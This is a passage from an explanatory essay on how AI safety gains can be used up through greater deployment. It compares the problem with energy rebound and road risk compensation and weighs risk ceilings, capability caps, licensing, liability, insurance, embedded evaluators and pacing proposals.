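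An offset of a given size is worse with AI than with energy, because no one could correct for it after a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Energy use, by contrast, builds up over years, and governments can measure it, tax it and tighten their policies if efficiency saves less than they had hoped.

Some serious AI risks build up gradually, however. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and damage to economic and political institutions, could accumulate until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Energy use is a closer comparison for these harms, since governments would have years to notice that extra use was cancelling out safety gains. But to notice, they would have to be measuring the harm, and damage to institutions is much harder to measure than fuel use.

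Finally, estimates for cars and appliances average the choices of thousands or millions of people, so one reckless driver hardly affects them. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems, and a single release could account for most of the offset in a given year, so even a reliable average from road safety would poorly predict what one of those companies will do.

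## How can a safety gain be kept from being used up?

Governments already limit energy rebound and risk compensation by restricting what people can do with a better machine. A carbon tax can offset the fall in running costs that efficiency brings. The driver with the more efficient car pays 9p per kilometre instead of 12p, so he drives further. A tax of 50p a litre would put his cost back to 12p, so he would have no reason to drive more than before and would save the full 300 litres a year. An efficiency standard on its own doesn't change the price of fuel, so it makes every kilometre cheaper.

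The tax would cost him £450 a year, and the government could return the revenue as an equal payment to every household. But a neighbour who still owned the old car would pay 16p per kilometre, and such losses make fuel taxes unpopular. France suspended a planned increase in 2018 after weeks of protests. The economist Julius Andersson compared Sweden's transport emissions with those of a weighted mix of similar countries, and estimated in 2019 that a carbon tax and VAT on fuel had together cut Sweden's emissions from transport by about 11 per cent in an average year. This is good evidence that higher fuel prices lower emissions, but it does not measure how much rebound the taxes prevented.

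An emissions cap fixes the total instead of the price. The EU issues a limited number of permits to power stations and factories, which can trade them. If one factory becomes more efficient, it can sell its spare permits to another, so emissions stay at the cap. Backfire is impossible, but the rebound is 100 per cent unless the government also lowers the cap. The EU lowers its cap every year, and by 2023 emissions under it were about 47 per cent below their 2005 level. Subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to this fall.

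Speed limits similarly restrict a driver with better brakes, because the limit doesn't rise when he buys a safer car. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of speed cameras for Cochrane in 2010. Fatal and serious crashes near the cameras fell by 11 to 44 per cent, although the reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best. IIHS estimated in 2019 that higher speed limits had caused almost 37,000 American deaths over 25 years. The main drawback of lower limits is longer trips. A 100-mile trip takes about 92 minutes at 65 miles an hour and 86 at 70. Governments may also raise limits because cars have become safer, in which case lawmakers, rather than drivers, offset the safety gain.

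### Ceilings on risk and capability

A company's rule for releasing models usually limits the risk of each model, much as an efficiency standard limits the fuel each car burns per kilometre. A ceiling on total risk would work more like an emissions cap. Suppose a regulator allowed the company in the running example 400 serious incidents a year. At 4 incidents per million tasks, the company reaches the ceiling at 100 million tasks. If an update cuts the rate to 2, the company can run 200 million tasks before reaching the ceiling, and doing so would use up the whole gain. If the regulator lowered the ceiling to 250 when the update arrived, the company could run only 125 million tasks. Incidents would then fall by at least 150, compared with the 200 expected if usage had stayed at 100 million tasks, so the rebound would be at most 25 per cent.

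A ceiling on catastrophic risk has to rely on estimates, because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that several outside groups, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and enforce a limit, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. AI Futures Project admits that this limit is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

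AI Futures Project thinks a monthly limit on the risk a company creates is the best form of regulation if governments do it well, because each company could meet the limit in the way that suited it best, such as by choosing a slower but safer design. But companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. The group also warns that a monthly limit may give companies little reason to do safety research that takes years to produce benefits. The limit would let companies speed up whenever their safety improved, so governments would have to keep lowering it to preserve the gains.

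A ceiling on capability would not loosen in this way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the computation used to train a system and a limit on how fast the system can run, so the proposal covers use as well as capability.

In Trammell's model with *k* = 1 and no such cap, raising safety work from 4 to 10 lowers survival from 0.47 to 0.41, because the developer raises its exposure from 3 to 9. If a law held exposure at 3, the same safety work would raise survival to 0.74. But people would lose whatever good the stronger systems would have done, and that loss would grow as safety improved. Governments would also need to check that nobody was cheating, and would have to tighten a limit on computation as better methods got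 more capability out of each chip.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

A regulator who sets a ceiling on risk has to guess how quickly safety research can bring risk below it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares ceilings with rules that fix how a company divides its computing power. It uses the scenario from Gan's study of racing labs, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Part of the danger comes from running a powerful model (a state risk) and part from building a stronger one (a transition risk). Safety research reduces both for every later model.

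We don't know how much protection a month of research provides. Gan assumed that a company's usual spending on safety removes 8.3 per cent of later danger each month. This matches the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent.

In the scenario, the ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is about 4.9 per cent a month. Running the final model with no safety knowledge would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 100 per cent.) Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the company needs at least 17.2 months. Gan allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the year a foreign rival would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as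 assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can keep the hazard below the ceiling and let the company finish on time.

One plan achieves both if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. For a year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and does not advance capability. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

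If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, 7.5 months of safety research would be enough to start with, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce what customers lose under a guarantee, even if the research itself did not improve.

If safety research is less productive than assumed, a ceiling on risk delays the company. Gan found a delay of 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter, by which time a rival would have caught up. A rule that fixes shares of computing power keeps the dates the same, but the risk varies. If safety research achieves nothing, one such rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous models without learning how to protect them.

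The two kinds of rule also have different effects if safety research turns out to be more productive than expected. A company under a ceiling can use some of the gain to finish sooner. A company with a fixed share of computing power for capability research cannot, so the whole gain lowers risk.

Gan tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares for safety and customers lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points but raised it by 24 under one set of assumptions. The ceiling slows a company mostly towards the end of the period, when it is already running dangerous models. That helps if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if the danger continues after the period ends.

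The AI Futures Project thinks delays are more valuable later, because smarter AI systems could then help with safety research. Under Gan's main assumptions, however, the best time to begin a year's pause was at the start. Month 9 was best when research became three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge no longer applied. In that case, pausing in month 9 left a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at the start.

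A monthly ceiling can also allow more total risk than it seems to. Thirty months at the limit would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, although the plan that begins with a year of safety research stays far below the limit most of the time. A risk budget for the whole period would limit the total directly.

All these figures rest on judgements about a hypothetical scenario, and Gan assumes that companies obey the rules and that regulators can measure the danger. Under a fixed share, a company that could use only 5 per cent of its computing power for capability research could still recover its speed by buying more chips.

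### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes risk assessments and approvals in advance, with requirements based on how much computing power a company uses. An international agency would certify each country's system, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Licensing is easier when there are few companies, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten US firms that build the most advanced systems.

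A licence can keep systems in the "dangerous valley" off the market. It does less to prevent offsets, because a regulator that approves every model below a fixed level of risk will approve more models as safety improves. A licence could also limit exposure. In the United States, a nuclear reactor's licence sets the maximum power at which it may run, and the operator needs approval to raise it. An AI licence could similarly limit a model's uses or the tools it may control, and require new approval before either expands. Companies and customers would face delays, even for harmless uses.

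A regulator also needs the power and the staff to refuse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If safer methods led companies to release models more often, an agency with the same staff would have less time for each one.

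### Liability and insurance

Liability would work like a carbon tax, making a developer pay for the harm its systems cause. In the dangerous valley example, a disaster costs the developer 10 and everyone else 90. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would deploy only when the chance of disaster was below society's limit of 5 per cent. Cutting the chance from 60 to 30 per cent would no longer lead to a release.

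This fails if the developer cannot pay the 90. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Compulsory insurance could solve the problem by making the developer pay in advance. At a 30 per cent chance of disaster, an insurer that charged the full expected cost would ask for 27, far more than the 5 the developer could gain.

Insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay part of each loss, inspect them, and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. But sceptics have found cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, since developers already lose sales when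 their products harm buyers.

Trout recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers. The insurer would not have to compete for customers by underpricing risk. The law would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer it alone owns, since the developer would then be paying its own losses. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, though the company did not fund the research.

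How insurers charge would affect the size of the offset. A flat annual premium would make extra use of an AI system free. An insurer could instead charge per task. In the running example, if each incident cost outsiders £10,000, the charge could be 4p before the update and 2p after it. Customers would still use the system more after the update, but only for tasks worth more to them than the expected harm to outsiders.

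Full liability could also be too strict. In the version of the example where customers also gain 15, society's limit is 20 per cent, but the developer would still refuse to deploy above 5 per cent unless it could charge customers for some of their gain. Insurers would have little past data on AI catastrophes for setting prices. No payment could compensate people for a disaster that killed them all.

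### Correcting perceived safety

Outside evaluators can prevent the part of an offset that comes from false confidence. In the earlier example, where customers overestimated an update, an accurate public report could have prevented 150 of the 450 incidents a year without making the system any safer.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with ongoing, employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether a company followed its stated practices and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Evaluators who could watch the training would be harder to mislead than those who saw only test scores. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR had this kind of access at Anthropic from mid-October.

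Accurate evaluation can also increase exposure. If hospitals had been underestimating how safe a model was, a favourable report would lead them to use it more. Most of them would be better off, but total risk could rise. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Evaluation findings also have little effect unless someone acts on them.

### What the rules limit now

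As of December 2026, no law in force in the EU or the United States limited the total risk from advanced AI. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, restrict a model or order it off the market. Developers must also report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on how officials interpret one definition. These powers apply to one model at a time, so a company could comply fully while its models became safer per task and customers used them far more.

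California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The voluntary White House Accord does not limit speed or use.

In November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before an advanced model could help improve its successors. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. If each new model takes 120 days to build with its predecessor's help, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent.

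A fixed wait does not get shorter when models become safer, so it is harder to use up a safety gain by speeding up. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a different speed limit, in which a company works out how fast it can safely advance with its current methods and promises not to go faster. Better methods would raise that limit. The company could also break its promise to avoid falling behind a less cautious rival.

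| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it limits | Does it limit total exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Risk from each model | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Weak internal controls | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, at some companies | False claims about safety | No |
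| Wait before a model helps build the next | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 proposed | Speed of self-improvement | Partly, by slowing growth in capability |
| Pacing across the industry | Proposed | Speed of development | Partly, and only if everyone takes part |

Even the pacing proposals mostly limit capability rather than use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced its delay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Amodei never promised to stop releasing models. He wrote that pacing means giving companies time to make models safe and evaluators time to confirm it.

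In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a letter in which 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing development, because no company wants to slow down alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that persuading rivals to match Anthropic's safety standards would not be enough, because those standards are still far too low.

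A law also faces political obstacles. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Punto Informatico wrote that the Democratic majority taking over Congress in January 2027 made a law more likely, but that Trump could veto it.

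### Which safety work to choose

Safety researchers can also choose projects whose gains developers are less able to offset. Trammell suggested improving the safety of moderately capable systems that developers will deploy anyway, without doing as much for the safety of stronger systems they are holding back. He also favoured work whose benefits arrive long before developers can respond with more capability. A safer tool for hospitals might qualify, because hospitals take years to expand their use of new tools.

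Safety improvements that developers underestimate also do better in Trammell's model. A researcher could in principle improve safety in secret, but he pointed out that developers usually have to know about a method to use it. Researchers can also study how dangerous systems are and tell decision-makers, or support policies that cap exposure. He gave this advice "all else equal" and knew of a strong argument for working on the most capable systems. Crowding out is less likely for work on systems several years away than for work on models that developers are about to sell.

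A simple example shows how the choice depends on what developers would otherwise do. Suppose a modest system that a developer will certainly deploy has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a stronger one has a 40 per cent chance. One project would cut the modest system's risk to 2 per cent. Another would cut the stronger system's risk to 18 per cent, which is low enough for a developer that had been holding it back to release it. Let *q* be the chance that someone would release the stronger system anyway. The second project lowers risk by 22 points if they would and raises it by 18 points if they would not, so on average it lowers risk by

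22*q* − 18(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 18 points

That exceeds the 2-point reduction from the modest system only if *q* is above 50 per cent. Below 45 per cent, the second project raises risk. But if it could cut the stronger system's risk to 2 per cent instead of 18, it would be the better choice whenever *q* was above 10 per cent. The case for working on the most capable systems is therefore strongest when competition is likely to force their release, or when the research can make them very safe.

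The two kinds of work also overlap, because lessons from today's systems may protect later ones. In Gan's scenario, pausing at the start for a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if everything learned still applies to the final models, but by 44 if half of it does not. Methods that carry over well also make the next model safer to release, which makes them more valuable but also easier for developers to offset.
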